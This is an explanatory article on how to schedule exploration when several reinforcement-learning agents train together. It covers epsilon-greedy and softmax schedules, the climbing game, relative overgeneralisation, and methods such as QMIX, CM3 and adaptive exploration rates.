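# Scheduling exploration when several agents learn together

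## Exploration, schedules and several learners at once

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, which in general gives a probability for each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, where a reward k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

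An agent that only repeats what has worked so far never finds out whether something else works better. It has to explore by trying actions that look worse, and most of those trials reduce its reward. A schedule sets how much the agent explores at each point in training. Choosing one is fairly routine for a single agent but much harder when several agents learn in one environment, because each agent's random trials also become part of what the others learn from.

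### Action values and the Q-learning update

Many methods learn an action value, written Q(s, a): the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Q-learning, the standard example, corrects its estimate after every step. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

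where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a corridor of five cells in which reaching either end stops the episode and only the bottom end pays a reward, of 1. All estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. In the first episode the agent happens to step from the last cell into the goal, so the value of "down" in that cell becomes 1. In the second episode it steps down into that cell from the one above and receives nothing, but the update gives 0 + 1 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1 the same step would have moved the estimate only to 0.09.

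The maximum in the Q-learning formula means that each update is calculated as if the agent will take its best action next, whatever it actually does. Q-learning can therefore learn the value of good behaviour while the agent behaves erratically. SARSA, a close relative, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including random moves. Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the estimates are stored in a table, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate decays properly. That guarantee covers one learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed.

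### Four ways to explore

An agent's greedy action is the one it currently rates best. With probability ε, called the exploration rate, an ε-greedy agent chooses uniformly at random from all its actions; otherwise it takes the greedy action. The random choice can also be the greedy action, so with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 0.95.

Such an agent ignores how close the contest is. A softmax policy (also called Boltzmann exploration) takes it into account, choosing action a with probability

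π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b and τ is the temperature. Murphy compares the two rules at ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. For estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 the softmax probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55; for 4 and 6 they are 0.12 and 0.88; for 1 and 9 the worse action has practically vanished. The ε-greedy probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95 in all three cases. The catch with a temperature is that it only has meaning relative to the size of the rewards: multiply every reward by ten, and τ = 1 behaves as τ = 0.1 did before. Some designs use both devices. The example policy in *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (2025) is a softmax mixed with uniform exploration at rate ε, which keeps every action's probability above a minimum.

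An entropy bonus adds β times the policy's entropy to the objective the agent maximises, mostly in methods that adjust a policy directly. Entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.69 for an even split between two actions. For a single decision with known values, the policy that maximises expected value plus β times entropy is the softmax with temperature β, so lowering β over training has much the same effect as lowering a temperature.

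All of these methods add randomness one step at a time, which is a poor way to reach distant rewards. If a reward lies behind ten particular moves in a row, each with four options, random choice finds it about once in a million attempts. An intrinsic bonus, an extra reward for novelty, gives the agent a reason to explore. A common form is c/√N(s, a), where N counts how often the agent has tried that action in that state, so the bonus for the hundredth try is a tenth of the bonus for the first. The bonus shrinks on its own as the agent explores, although a designer can also schedule the weight c.

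### The common schedules

The simplest schedule is a constant exploration rate. The Q-learning listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps ε at 0.1 by default for all of its 10,000 episodes. Murphy points out that such an agent never stops trying every action, even those it has good reason to think are bad. The usual advice is therefore to explore early and follow the best-known policy later, as *Controlling Fish Schools via Reinforcement Learning of Virtual Fish Movement* (2026) states.

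Most exploration schedules follow one of three formulas. Let ε₀ be the starting exploration rate, ε_min the floor (the rate kept after the decay ends), T the annealing length (the number of steps the decay takes) and t the current step.

- Linear with a floor: ε_t = max(ε_min, ε₀ − (ε₀ − ε_min) · t/T)
- Exponential: ε_t = max(ε_min, ε₀ · d^t), with d slightly below 1
- 1/t: ε_t = ε₀ / (1 + t/k), with k setting the pace

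*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) has a well-known example of the linear form, lowering ε from 1.0 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps and then holding it there. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead lowers ε by the same amount each episode over the whole run, typically from 0.95 to 0.05. The Q-learning pseudocode in *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a starting rate and a decay factor, which are the parameters of the exponential form.

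All three schedules in the table below start at 1 and reach 0.05 after 50,000 steps, which requires d ≈ 0.99994 and k ≈ 2,632. The linear and exponential schedules have a floor of 0.05, but the 1/t schedule has none.

| Schedule | ε at step 10,000 | ε at step 25,000 | ε at step 100,000 | Expected random draws in the first 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.05 | about 26,000 |
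| Exponential | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.05 | about 16,000 |
| 1/t | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 | about 8,000 |

So "from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps" doesn't specify the shape of the curve. The three curves share both endpoints, but one agent explores more than three times as much as another.

The schedules also differ late in training. Murphy notes that SARSA converges to the optimal values if exploration fades to zero and the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. A 1/t schedule can satisfy both conditions if t counts the visits to each state separately, because the sum of 1/t grows without limit. An exponential schedule without a floor fails the second condition, because with the d used here the agent would make only about 16,700 random draws, however long it trained. A floor keeps the agent exploring, but its policy then never stops making random moves during training.

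### Several learners

With several agents, the environment responds to the joint action, the combination of actions that all agents take at one step. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. The usual formal model is the stochastic game. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, the joint actions, a reward for each agent and a rule that gives the probability of the next state. Often each agent sees only part of the state and must act on its own history of observations.

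Rewards determine whether a game is cooperative, adversarial or mixed-motive. In a cooperative setting, the agents' goals align, and often all agents receive the same reward, as when a team of robots earns one point per delivered parcel. In an adversarial setting, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive setting, each agent has its own reward, and their interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first.

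The most direct way to train such a group is independent learning, in which each agent runs ordinary Q-learning and treats the others as part of the environment. This environment keeps changing because the others are learning too, a problem called non-stationarity. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) list it first among four challenges in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ahead of equilibrium selection, credit assignment and scaling to many agents. Huh and Mohapatra stress that the change comes from the other agents' structured learning, so an agent cannot average it away like simple noise.

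The effect is easy to compute in a small game from Rashid and colleagues. Agent 1 first picks which of two payoff tables the pair will face. In the first table, every joint action gives both agents a reward of 7. In the second, each agent chooses A or B, and the reward is 0 for two As, 1 for one of each and 8 for two Bs. The researchers kept ε at 1 for all 10,000 training steps, so both agents always acted at random during training. The policies learned by independent Q-learners then got a reward of 7, one less than the best possible.

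If the partner plays B with probability q, then B in the second table is worth 1 + 7q. Against a random partner, q is 0.5 and B is worth 4.5, so the safe table looks better. If the partner keeps B as its greedy action but lowers its exploration rate ε to 0.05, it plays B 97.5% of the time, B is worth about 7.8, and the second table becomes the better choice. The two tables are worth the same at ε ≈ 0.29. The exploration schedule alone changes the value that agent 1 is trying to learn, since the payoffs and the partner's greedy action stay the same.

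Because of this, as Rashid and colleagues note, independent Q-learning has no convergence guarantee even with infinite exploration. They tested it on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 14 combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit. Independent learners still won 99% of test battles in one scenario with large armies, more than any other method they tried, but they won none in the five hardest scenarios.

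### Replay memory, central training and value decomposition

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of action values with a neural network, which learns poorly from a stream of near-identical consecutive steps. A replay memory stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and the network trains on random samples of them. This makes the samples less correlated and lets the agent use each experience many times. The drawback with several learners is that the memory also preserves how the others used to behave. Rashid and colleagues keep the latest 5,000 episodes and reduce exploration to its minimum over 50,000 steps. At 53 steps per episode, the length of one battle they plot, exploration reaches that minimum in fewer than 1,000 episodes, but the first, fully random episodes stay in the memory until about step 265,000.

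Agents are often trained in a simulator, where the designer has access to everything. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use the full state, the other agents' policies or an estimate of the joint value during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the idea "quite vague" and counts anything unavailable at execution as central information. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), these methods are more common than those that are centralised throughout or those that are never centralised. Central training does not by itself coordinate exploration. In the code of Rashid and colleagues, for example, every agent uses the same ε but makes its own random draw, a choice they describe as an implementation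 detail.

Value decomposition is the main way to use central training with Q-learning when the agents share a reward. The algorithm learns one value for the team, Q_tot, built from one value function per agent, so that each agent's greedy action is also its part of the team's best joint action. The earlier method VDN adds the agents' values. QMIX, proposed by Rashid and colleagues, combines them through a "mixing" network, which can be nonlinear but never lowers Q_tot when an agent's value rises. A separate network takes the full state as input and sets the mixing weights, which it keeps non-negative. In the small game, with all four joint actions equally frequent, the closest additive fit to the second payoff table puts two Bs at 6.5, so VDN chooses the safe 7. QMIX can represent the true 8 and earned it under the same fully random exploration. However, no monotonic mixture could represent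 the table if the payoff for two As were 2 instead of 0, because each agent's best action would then depend on what the other does at that moment.

### How much should each learner explore, and when?

Fully random play was enough for QMIX in a two-step game. In the StarCraft scenarios, its exploration rate decayed on a schedule, but it faced far more joint actions at every step because their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. It won at most 3% of battles in three of the five hardest scenarios. Rashid and colleagues suspect that exploration is the bottleneck there. More exploration would not obviously help, because the chance that at least one agent moves randomly rises with team size. Even with each agent's exploration rate at a floor of 0.05, at least one of ten agents explores on about 40% of steps.

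A designer must decide how much exploration to start with, how fast to reduce it, how much to keep, and whether all agents should follow the same rule. A common intuition is that agents should first learn from their own experience of the environment and later learn to coordinate. If that is right, the schedule determines when they move from one to the other.

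## How one learner's exploration changes what the others learn

If n agents explore independently at the same rate ε, the chance that none of them explores at a given step is (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

ψ = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012), a survey of learners that cannot see one another's actions, defines global exploration, ψ, as the probability that at least one agent explores at a given step. If each agent explores with probability ε = 0.05, ψ is about 10% for two agents, 40% for ten and 75% for 27, the size of the largest team in the StarCraft challenge. For small rates, ψ is roughly nε, where n is the number of agents, so holding ψ at 10% means setting each agent's rate roughly in inverse proportion to team size, at about 0.05 for two agents, 0.01 for ten and 0.004 for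 27.

The formula counts all random draws, including those that select the greedy action. With m actions, an agent departs from its greedy action with probability ε(1 − 1/m). In a team of ten with two actions each and ε = 0.05, at least one agent departs on 22% of steps, not the 40% the formula gives. With a dozen actions each, the difference nearly disappears. Definitions of exploration also vary. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, count a choice as exploration only if the agent picks something other than its best-rated action, so the same nominal rate causes more disturbance.

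An agent's exploration does not always affect every other agent. Matignon and colleagues trained 270 agents, each driving one actuator of a simulated surface that pushes an object towards a goal. With ε = 0.0005, at least one of the 270 agents explores on about 13% of steps. But at most 16 actuators lie under or beside the object, and at least one of those 16 agents explores on less than 1% of steps. The relevant n for an agent is therefore the number of agents whose actions can change its reward.

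### The alter-exploration problem

When its reward drops, an independent learner cannot tell whether a teammate tried a random action, a teammate permanently changed its policy, or the environment is random. Matignon and colleagues call the resulting vicious circle the alter-exploration problem. One agent explores, the others adapt as if it had changed its policy, and their adaptation then disturbs the first agent.

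Claus and Boutilier's climbing game is small enough that we can trace, move by move, how one agent's exploration changes what the other learns. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the pair of choices.

| | Column player: A | Column player: B | Column player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
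| **Row player: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the two have settled on A and A, for 11, and the column player tries B once. The row player receives −30. With a learning rate of 0.9, its estimate for A falls from 11 to −25.9, and it switches to C, which it estimates at 0. When the column player returns to A, both receive 0. If the column player then tries C before the row player retries A, both receive 5, so a single random move has lowered their payoff from 11 to 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same −30 lowers the row player's estimate for A only to 6.9, and it stays with A.

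A learning rate of 1 is fine for a single agent in a deterministic environment, but it doesn't work for several agents because a partner's exploration can change the result of the same action. Matignon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when global exploration is about 0.1, based on their experience rather than a derivation. With a low learning rate, each trial changes the estimate only slightly, so the estimate settles near an average over everything the partner does, and that average can favour the wrong action.

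### The climbing game, threshold by threshold

Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, the row player's three actions are worth

- A: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- B: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- C: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

For the row player, C looks best by a wide margin, although no payoff in its row exceeds 5. The column player's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also prefers C. Two agents that begin with fully random play will both end up with C as their greedy action.

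As a player explores less, it becomes more predictable, and the values of its partner's actions change. If the column player's greedy action is A, it plays A with probability 1 − 2ε/3, and B and C with probability ε/3 each. For the row player, A is then worth 11(1 − 2ε/3) − 30(ε/3) = 11 − 17.33ε, and C is worth 5ε/3. A is better when 11 > 19ε, or when ε is below about 0.58. The same calculation gives the other thresholds.

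| Who is choosing | Partner's greedy action | Value of the more ambitious action | Value of C | Ambitious action is better while |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row player | A | A: 11 − 17.33ε | 1.67ε | ε < 0.58 |
| Column player | A | A: 11 − 17.33ε | 3.67ε | ε < 0.52 |
| Row player | C | B: 6 − 11.67ε | 5 − 3.33ε | ε < 0.12 |
| Column player | B | B: 7 − 14.67ε | 6 − 2.33ε | ε < 0.08 |

A pair that already plays A and A can keep its reward of 11 at exploration rates up to about 0.52. But the pair that comes out of random play is on C and C, and stays there until ε drops below 0.12. Then the row player moves to B, because this raises the reward from 5 to 6 and the column player now causes the −30 rarely enough for the move to be worthwhile. The column player follows only when ε drops below 0.08, because moving to B raises the reward from 6 to 7 but exposes it to the −30 whenever the row player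 tries A. After that they stay on B and B, for a reward of 7.

The agents never reach the payoff of 11. Against a partner whose greedy action is B or C, A is not the best choice at any exploration rate between 0 and 1. Raising the exploration rate again doesn't help, because the column player goes back to C above 0.08 and the row player follows above 0.12. Both agents would have to switch to A at the same time, and a learner that adjusts only its own action has no reason to switch first.

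A common schedule decays exploration linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps. If the estimates keep up with the partner's behaviour, a pair on A could stay there from about step 25,000, but by then both agents have long preferred C. The row player moves to B around step 46,300 and the column player around step 48,400, so all the improvement in coordination happens in the last 8% of the decay. With a floor of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the agents would stop halfway, with the row player on B and the column player on C. That pair earns 6 when nobody explores, and it isn't an equilibrium of the game without exploration, because the column player would gain by switching.

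Claus and Boutilier observed the same order of moves in simulation. Their learners almost always began on C and C, then the row player found B, the column player followed, and both stayed there. They used softmax exploration with a falling temperature, which tries actions less often the lower their estimated reward, so the numerical thresholds above don't apply to their runs, but the explanation does. The row player has to sample B often enough while the column player is not exploring, and under a decaying schedule most samples of B happen that way.

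Claus and Boutilier also state a convergence theorem for repeated games with a shared reward. If the learning rate decays suitably, each agent tries each action infinitely often with some randomness, and the probability of exploring goes to zero, then the agents almost surely end up in an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium they reach and gives little information about how long it takes, and Claus and Boutilier doubt its practical value in complicated games. The row player tries B by chance about once in 37 steps at ε = 0.08, but only about once in 300 at ε = 0.01. Later moves up therefore take longer, which is one reason not to cut exploration too early.

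Matignon and colleagues ran the climbing game 500 times with independent Q-learners and a hand-tuned temperature schedule. The learners finished on the joint action with reward 11 in 16% of runs. The thresholds above imply 0%, but they assume that estimates settle near their averages. At the learning rate of 0.9 used here, an estimate mostly reflects the last reward or two, so a few lucky 11s in a row could probably move both agents to A. This method is unreliable because, at the same learning rate, a single −30 can move them away again.

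### Relative overgeneralisation

The preference for C in the climbing game is an example of relative overgeneralisation, the tendency to prefer an action that does well on average against varied partner behaviour over one that is best with the right partner action. The term comes from evolutionary computation. In cooperative coevolution, separate populations each evolve one part of a solution, and an individual's score depends on the partners it meets. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* reports that Wiegand named the problem and found that averaging over all partners rewarded "jacks-of-all-trades", which did reasonably well with the average collaborator. A broad region of joint actions with lower payoffs then attracts the search more than a narrow region with higher payoffs.

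More random exploration doesn't solve this problem. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, stress Wiegand's result that players get "actively sucked into" poor optima even when they choose actions highly randomly. Their example has no penalties. The rows of its payoff table are (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7), so against a random partner the three actions are worth 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33. The agents drift to the third action, which pays 7 when both choose it. Once they are there, switching to the first action is worth 3.33ε at exploration rate ε, which is always less than the 7 − 2.67ε from staying. If the agents had started on the 10, they would have stayed there at any rate below about 0.91. Penalties make good coordination more fragile, but agents can fail to find it even without them.

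Wei and Luke add that the pathology needs at least three actions per agent, which is why it often doesn't appear in small test problems. To see why two actions aren't enough for two agents with a shared reward, suppose the reward is 10 when both choose A, 5 when both choose B, x when only the row player chooses A, and y when only the column player does. Against a random partner, the row player prefers B only if 5 + y > 10 + x, and the column player only if 5 + x > 10 + y. Adding the two inequalities gives 10 > 20, which is impossible, so random play can mislead one of them but not both. With individual rewards, two actions are enough for the pathology to occur.

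Better estimates alone would not fix this, because agents can settle on a worse outcome even when they know the exact value of each action. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this in a gridworld where two agents each control one coordinate of a shared position. The best place to stop is (2, 2), but if one agent slips to 1 or 3, both lose 10. Stopping at (4, 4) gives a smaller reward, but slips there do less harm. The experiment computes the action values exactly, and agents that maximise the average reward still tend to gather at (4, 4). That is the right choice with an unreliable partner, but the partner is unreliable largely because it is still training.

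Recording the partner's actions is not enough either. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that see each other's actions and learn a value for every joint action. These agents did only slightly better than independent learners in a simple coordination game. Such an agent still chooses its own action by weighting the joint values by how often it expects the partner to take each action, so it ends up with much the same average as an independent learner.

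Atif, Atif, Hajji and Shaikh (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, separated what a team learns from how it acts on it. Two predators chased two prey on a grid and shared one table of values for their 25 joint actions. In the standard version, each predator averaged the table over its partner's five actions with equal weight, as if the partner's exploration rate were 1, although the actual rate had fallen to 0.1 early in training. In the other version, both took the best joint action. On a 5×5 grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this change cut the time to make two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7.

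On an 8×8 grid, however, taking the best joint action made the predators 6 to 15% slower in every setting. On 80 to 94% of visits there, the team had never tried the joint action it rated best, compared with 14 to 27% on the small grid. Atif and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the slowdown, though they didn't test it directly. An agent that knows the value of the good joint action can avoid averaging over its partner's random moves, but learning that value also takes exploration, and more than learning the values of one agent's actions would.

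### Tasks with many steps

In a matrix game, each random move decides one reward. In a longer task, some random moves barely affect the outcome, while others decide the whole episode. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish exploration that only adds a collision or a detour from exploration that changes which plan an agent carries out. At ε = 0.05, an agent gets through 50 steps without a random draw only about 8% of the time, so nearly every episode contains some noise, and its effect depends on whether the team can recover.

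A test by Matignon and colleagues shows that whether an exploration rate is low enough for agents to learn to coordinate depends partly on the penalty for failing to. In a game with six states, the first agent chooses between a safe route worth 7 and a route worth more if both agents then pick matching actions. They fixed ε at 0.05 throughout, which put global exploration at just under 10%, and trained independent Q-learners for 10,000 steps in each of 200 runs. With no penalty for a mismatch, all runs ended on the better route. With a penalty of 100, only 6% did, and the other 94% ended on the safe one.

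The effect persists after the agents stop exploring. In another of their tests, two predators had to catch a prey on a 10×10 grid, with a reward of 10 for a capture and a penalty of 50 if one of them attacked without support or the two collided. Global exploration during training was 0.1, but the researchers counted captures in separate trials in which both agents took only greedy actions. Independent Q-learners made the fewest captures of the four methods tested. They also received the fewest penalties, 2,325 over the last 1,000 trials, against 3,333 to 6,109 for the others. This pattern is consistent with agents having learned to avoid joint attacks because their partners' exploratory moves used to spoil them. The results don't prove this, because the predators' moves also failed at random one time in five, which would have encouraged caution even in a well-coordinated pair.

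Seeing what a teammate is doing helps an agent if it happens before the agent commits to a choice. Palmer and colleagues built a firefighting game on the climbing game's payoffs, in which each agent makes one irrevocable choice per episode. Their learners partly ignored low rewards, because a teammate's mistake may have caused them. The agents mostly learned the better joint policies when they could watch each other while choosing, but settled on poorer ones when they had to choose out of each other's sight. An agent that sees a teammate making a mistake can change its own choice in time, so it doesn't need to play safe in advance against everything the teammate might try.

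### The threshold falls as the team grows

The climbing game has only two agents. To see what team size does, take n agents who each decide whether to join a common project. Joining pays +1 if everyone joins and −1 otherwise, and staying out pays 0. Suppose joining is already everyone's greedy action. Each of the others then actually joins with probability 1 − ε/2, because half of its random draws land on joining anyway. For any one agent, joining is worth

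2(1 − ε/2)^(n−1) − 1

This is positive as long as the other n − 1 agents all join more than half the time, which gives

ε < 2(1 − 2^(−1/(n−1)))

or roughly 1.4/(n − 1) for large teams.

| Agents | Joining is worthwhile while |
|---|---|
| 3 | ε < 0.59 |
| 10 | ε < 0.15 |
| 20 | ε < 0.07 |
| 50 | ε < 0.03 |

With the common exploration floor of 0.05, teams of up to 28 can sustain joining. In a team of 50 at that floor, every agent correctly learns that joining has a negative average payoff, even though all 50 would join if they stopped exploring. Because the learned values are correct, an analyst inspecting them would find nothing wrong with any agent.

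These numbers depend on the penalty for a failed attempt and on how many members can be missing without the project failing. If the penalty is 9 instead of 1, ten agents need an exploration rate below about 0.023 instead of 0.15. If the project can succeed with one member missing, the limit for ten agents rises to about 0.36. Requiring every member every time is close to the worst case. Real tasks often don't require this, and the smart surface, where 16 of the 270 agents are relevant, is one example.

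Matignon and colleagues tested a milder game with two to five agents. The best outcome requires at least half the team to choose one action and the rest to choose another, and the team receives a penalty of 100 if too few choose the first. With deterministic rewards, independent Q-learners found the best outcome in all 500 runs at every team size. They needed a hand-tuned schedule that lowered the temperature more slowly for larger teams, and the runs grew from 10,000 rounds for two agents to 80,000 for five. When the researchers made the reward for the second-best outcome random, the success rate was 98% with three agents but 6% with four. The learners then had to distinguish randomness in the reward from variation caused by their teammates' exploration, which increases with team size.

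In the joining game, no choice of ε would have got the team to start joining together. Under fully random play, all ten agents join about once in 1,000 steps, and the average reward for joining is −0.996, so every agent learns to stay out. Lowering ε makes this worse because the others then join even less often. A single success changes little. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises an agent's estimate for joining from −1 to −0.8, and it would take seven successes in a row to raise the estimate above 0. Low exploration can protect coordination once a team has found it, but it may not help the team find it.

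## From individual experience to joint behaviour over training

Agents need experience to learn to coordinate well, and training time is limited, so a designer has to decide what kind of experience they should gather at each stage. The common intuition is that they should first learn how the environment responds to their own actions and later learn how their partners behave.

### The case for starting with individual experience

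Some of what an agent learns stays true throughout training, but what it learns about its teammates goes out of date. A warehouse robot can use what it learns about how far it slides when it brakes, or which aisles are dead ends, whatever its teammates do. But if the exploration rate decays linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, a partner acts randomly with probability 0.81 at step 10,000 and only 0.05 at step 50,000, and its greedy action may have changed several times in between. An agent that measured its partner's habits at step 10,000 would have to measure them again. Once the partners' policies settle, such measurements stay accurate for longer, so they become worth collecting.

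Agents also need some individual skill before they can practise together. For example, two cars can learn to let each other merge only if both can drive to the merge. Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2018) point out in *CM3* that agents making no progress towards their own goals rarely reach situations where cooperation matters, so they learn little about it from exploring.

Searching individual behaviour first also adds few steps. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) considers two players with l actions each, in a game whose reward depends on only one player's action. The number of steps they need to find the best reward grows with l if they search each player's actions separately, and with l² if they search all pairs of actions. With 20 actions each, that is roughly 20 steps against 400. If the reward depends on both players,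 they still have to search the pairs, but searching individual actions first adds only about 5% more steps.

### Habits from random partners

This argument is weakened by the fact that a single action value mixes what the agent has learned about the environment with what it has learned about its partners. If the agent learns that value among random partners, relative overgeneralisation makes safe actions look best. The agent then rarely revisits the actions it has rated poorly. With five actions and ε = 0.05, it takes each of them on 1% of steps. Early individual experience is therefore a good guide to braking distances and dead ends, but a poor guide to actions that work only when the partner chooses the right action too.

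Yang and colleagues acknowledge that when a task needs precise coordination, exploratory moves easily lead to penalties, and the agents may learn to avoid the coordination problem altogether.

Such a habit can persist after its cause is gone. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that controls a team of five heroes in the video game Dota 2. Early in training, the heroes were too weak to beat Roshan, a powerful creature that stays at a fixed place on the map. By the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to approach it. The developers then set Roshan's health at random in each training game, anywhere from zero to full, so that weak heroes could sometimes win. This habit came from the heroes' own weakness, but a habit learned from random partners could persist in the same way.

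### Two early staged schemes

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of random partners by starting training without any. In the first stage of their method, CM3, a single agent learns to reach any of its possible goals. In the second stage, all agents start from that agent's trained network, with new parts added for observing the others, and continue training together.

In three navigation tasks, CM3 converged more than 15,000 episodes sooner than independent learners after only 1,000 single-agent episodes, though the independent learners eventually performed just as well. In a game based on checkers, in which each agent has to clear the other's path, CM3 needed 5,000 single-agent episodes and converged 10,000 episodes sooner than QMIX. The same network learned more slowly and less stably without the first stage. Each result comes from only three runs. In a lane-merging task, QMIX did about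 as well as CM3. The cars in that task start in positions that already require cooperation, and Yang and colleagues think the main difficulty is credit assignment rather than exploration.

CM3 is good evidence for learning individual skills first, but it provides little evidence about agents that learn those skills among randomly acting partners, as happens under an ordinary exploration schedule.

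OpenAI Five kept all five heroes in the game and changed their rewards instead. If hero i earns ρ_i and the average over the five heroes is ρ̄, the hero is trained on

r_i = (1 − w) ρ_i + w ρ̄

where the developers call the weight w "team spirit". At w = 0.3, a hero's own reward has a weight of 0.76 and each teammate's has 0.06. At w = 0.8, these weights are 0.36 and 0.16. A low w gives the hero a clearer signal about its own actions, while w = 1 corresponds to what the developers actually want, which is success for the team.

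In a two-month training run, the developers started w at 0.3 and began raising it to 0.8 on day 13. They had also compared fixed values of w in smaller runs that covered only early training. A value of 0 worked best at the very start, and 0.5 reached medium skill levels fastest. They expected 1 to be best later, but these runs were too short to show it.

Team spirit schedules how the heroes share rewards, not how they explore. An entropy bonus encouraged exploration, and its weight stayed at 0.01 until day 33, then fell to 0.001. Reward sharing increased 20 days before that drop. The developers call this schedule "far from optimized", and they didn't compare it with other timings.

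One accident in that run suggests that the order of learning matters. An item called Divine Rapier was available from the start, and the heroes' skill fell as they began to use it. When the developers repeated the run without the item, skill kept rising. An earlier ten-month run did not have this problem. The developers suspect this was because they had added the item only after raising w to 1, when the heroes already shared all their rewards.

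### When each agent should explore alone

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue for nearly the opposite order in *Self-Motivated Multi-Agent Exploration*. They say an agent that doesn't yet know how its team behaves should first learn to cooperate. Once cooperation works, it should explore more on its own, because the team may be stuck in a local optimum.

Each agent in the method has a team policy, provided by QMIX, and an exploration policy. The exploration policy is trained on a bonus for observations the agent has rarely made, plus half the task reward. At each step, the agent follows the exploration policy with probability p, which serves the same purpose as ε in ε-greedy exploration, except that the exploratory actions are not uniformly random.

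To set p, a neural network predicts the agent's action from what the other agents observe. The network's loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the action the agent really took), so a loss of 0.6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.55 and a loss of 1.5 to one of 0.22. Zhang and colleagues take a low loss as a sign that the agent is responding to its teammates' situation. They update p every five episodes:

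- If the loss is at or above a threshold, p drops to 0.04 at once.
- If the loss is below the threshold, p rises by a tenth of the distance between 0.04 and an upper limit of 0.3 or 0.4, until it reaches the limit.

The rise therefore takes at least 50 episodes, while the drop takes a single update. The upper limit declines to 0.04 by the end of training. Before the rule takes over, p falls from 1 to 0.05 during the first 50,000 steps, as in ordinary QMIX. So these agents begin with heavy individual exploration, but only for the first 2.5% of a 2-million-step run.

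Zhang and colleagues followed one agent through a run on 6h_vs_8z, a StarCraft scenario with six units against eight. The agent's p first peaked around step 240,000, when the team was winning no test battles, and dipped around 510,000, when the team began to improve. It peaked again around 960,000, when the win rate dropped, and was low at the end, when the win rate was highest. The rule forces the low value at the end. It may also produce some of the earlier swings, because an agent that explores more is harder to predict, which raises the loss and returns p to 0.04.

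An ablation on the same scenario, with five runs per method, tested the two parts of the design separately. With the exploration policy but a fixed final p, the team did only slightly better than plain QMIX. With the adaptive p but uniformly random exploratory actions, it did much better, with a final win rate similar to the full method's. Most of the benefit therefore came from adapting p. Some of that benefit may come from exploring more overall rather than at the right time, because plain QMIX also improved on this scenario when Zhang and colleagues raised its exploration floor from 0.05 to 0.2. On another very hard scenario, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the full method beat QMIX, but its final win rate was not high.

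Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2025), in *AIR*, vary the kind of exploration as well as the amount. They train a classifier to recognise which agent produced a given history h and action u. If q(k | h, u) is the probability it assigns to agent k, that agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q_k(h, u) − λ ln q(k | h, u)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the classifier assigns agent k a probability of 0.9 after one action and 0.1 after another. The first action gets a bonus of 0.05 and the second a bonus of 1.15, so the agent is drawn towards actions that are untypical of it. Zhou and colleagues call this individual exploration. With λ = −0.5, the bonuses become −0.05 and −1.15, and the agent is drawn towards actions that set it apart from its teammates. They call this collective exploration, because agents that behave differently explore more as a group. If all n agents behave identically, q is 1/n for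 every action, so the bonus is always the same and doesn't affect which action an agent prefers.

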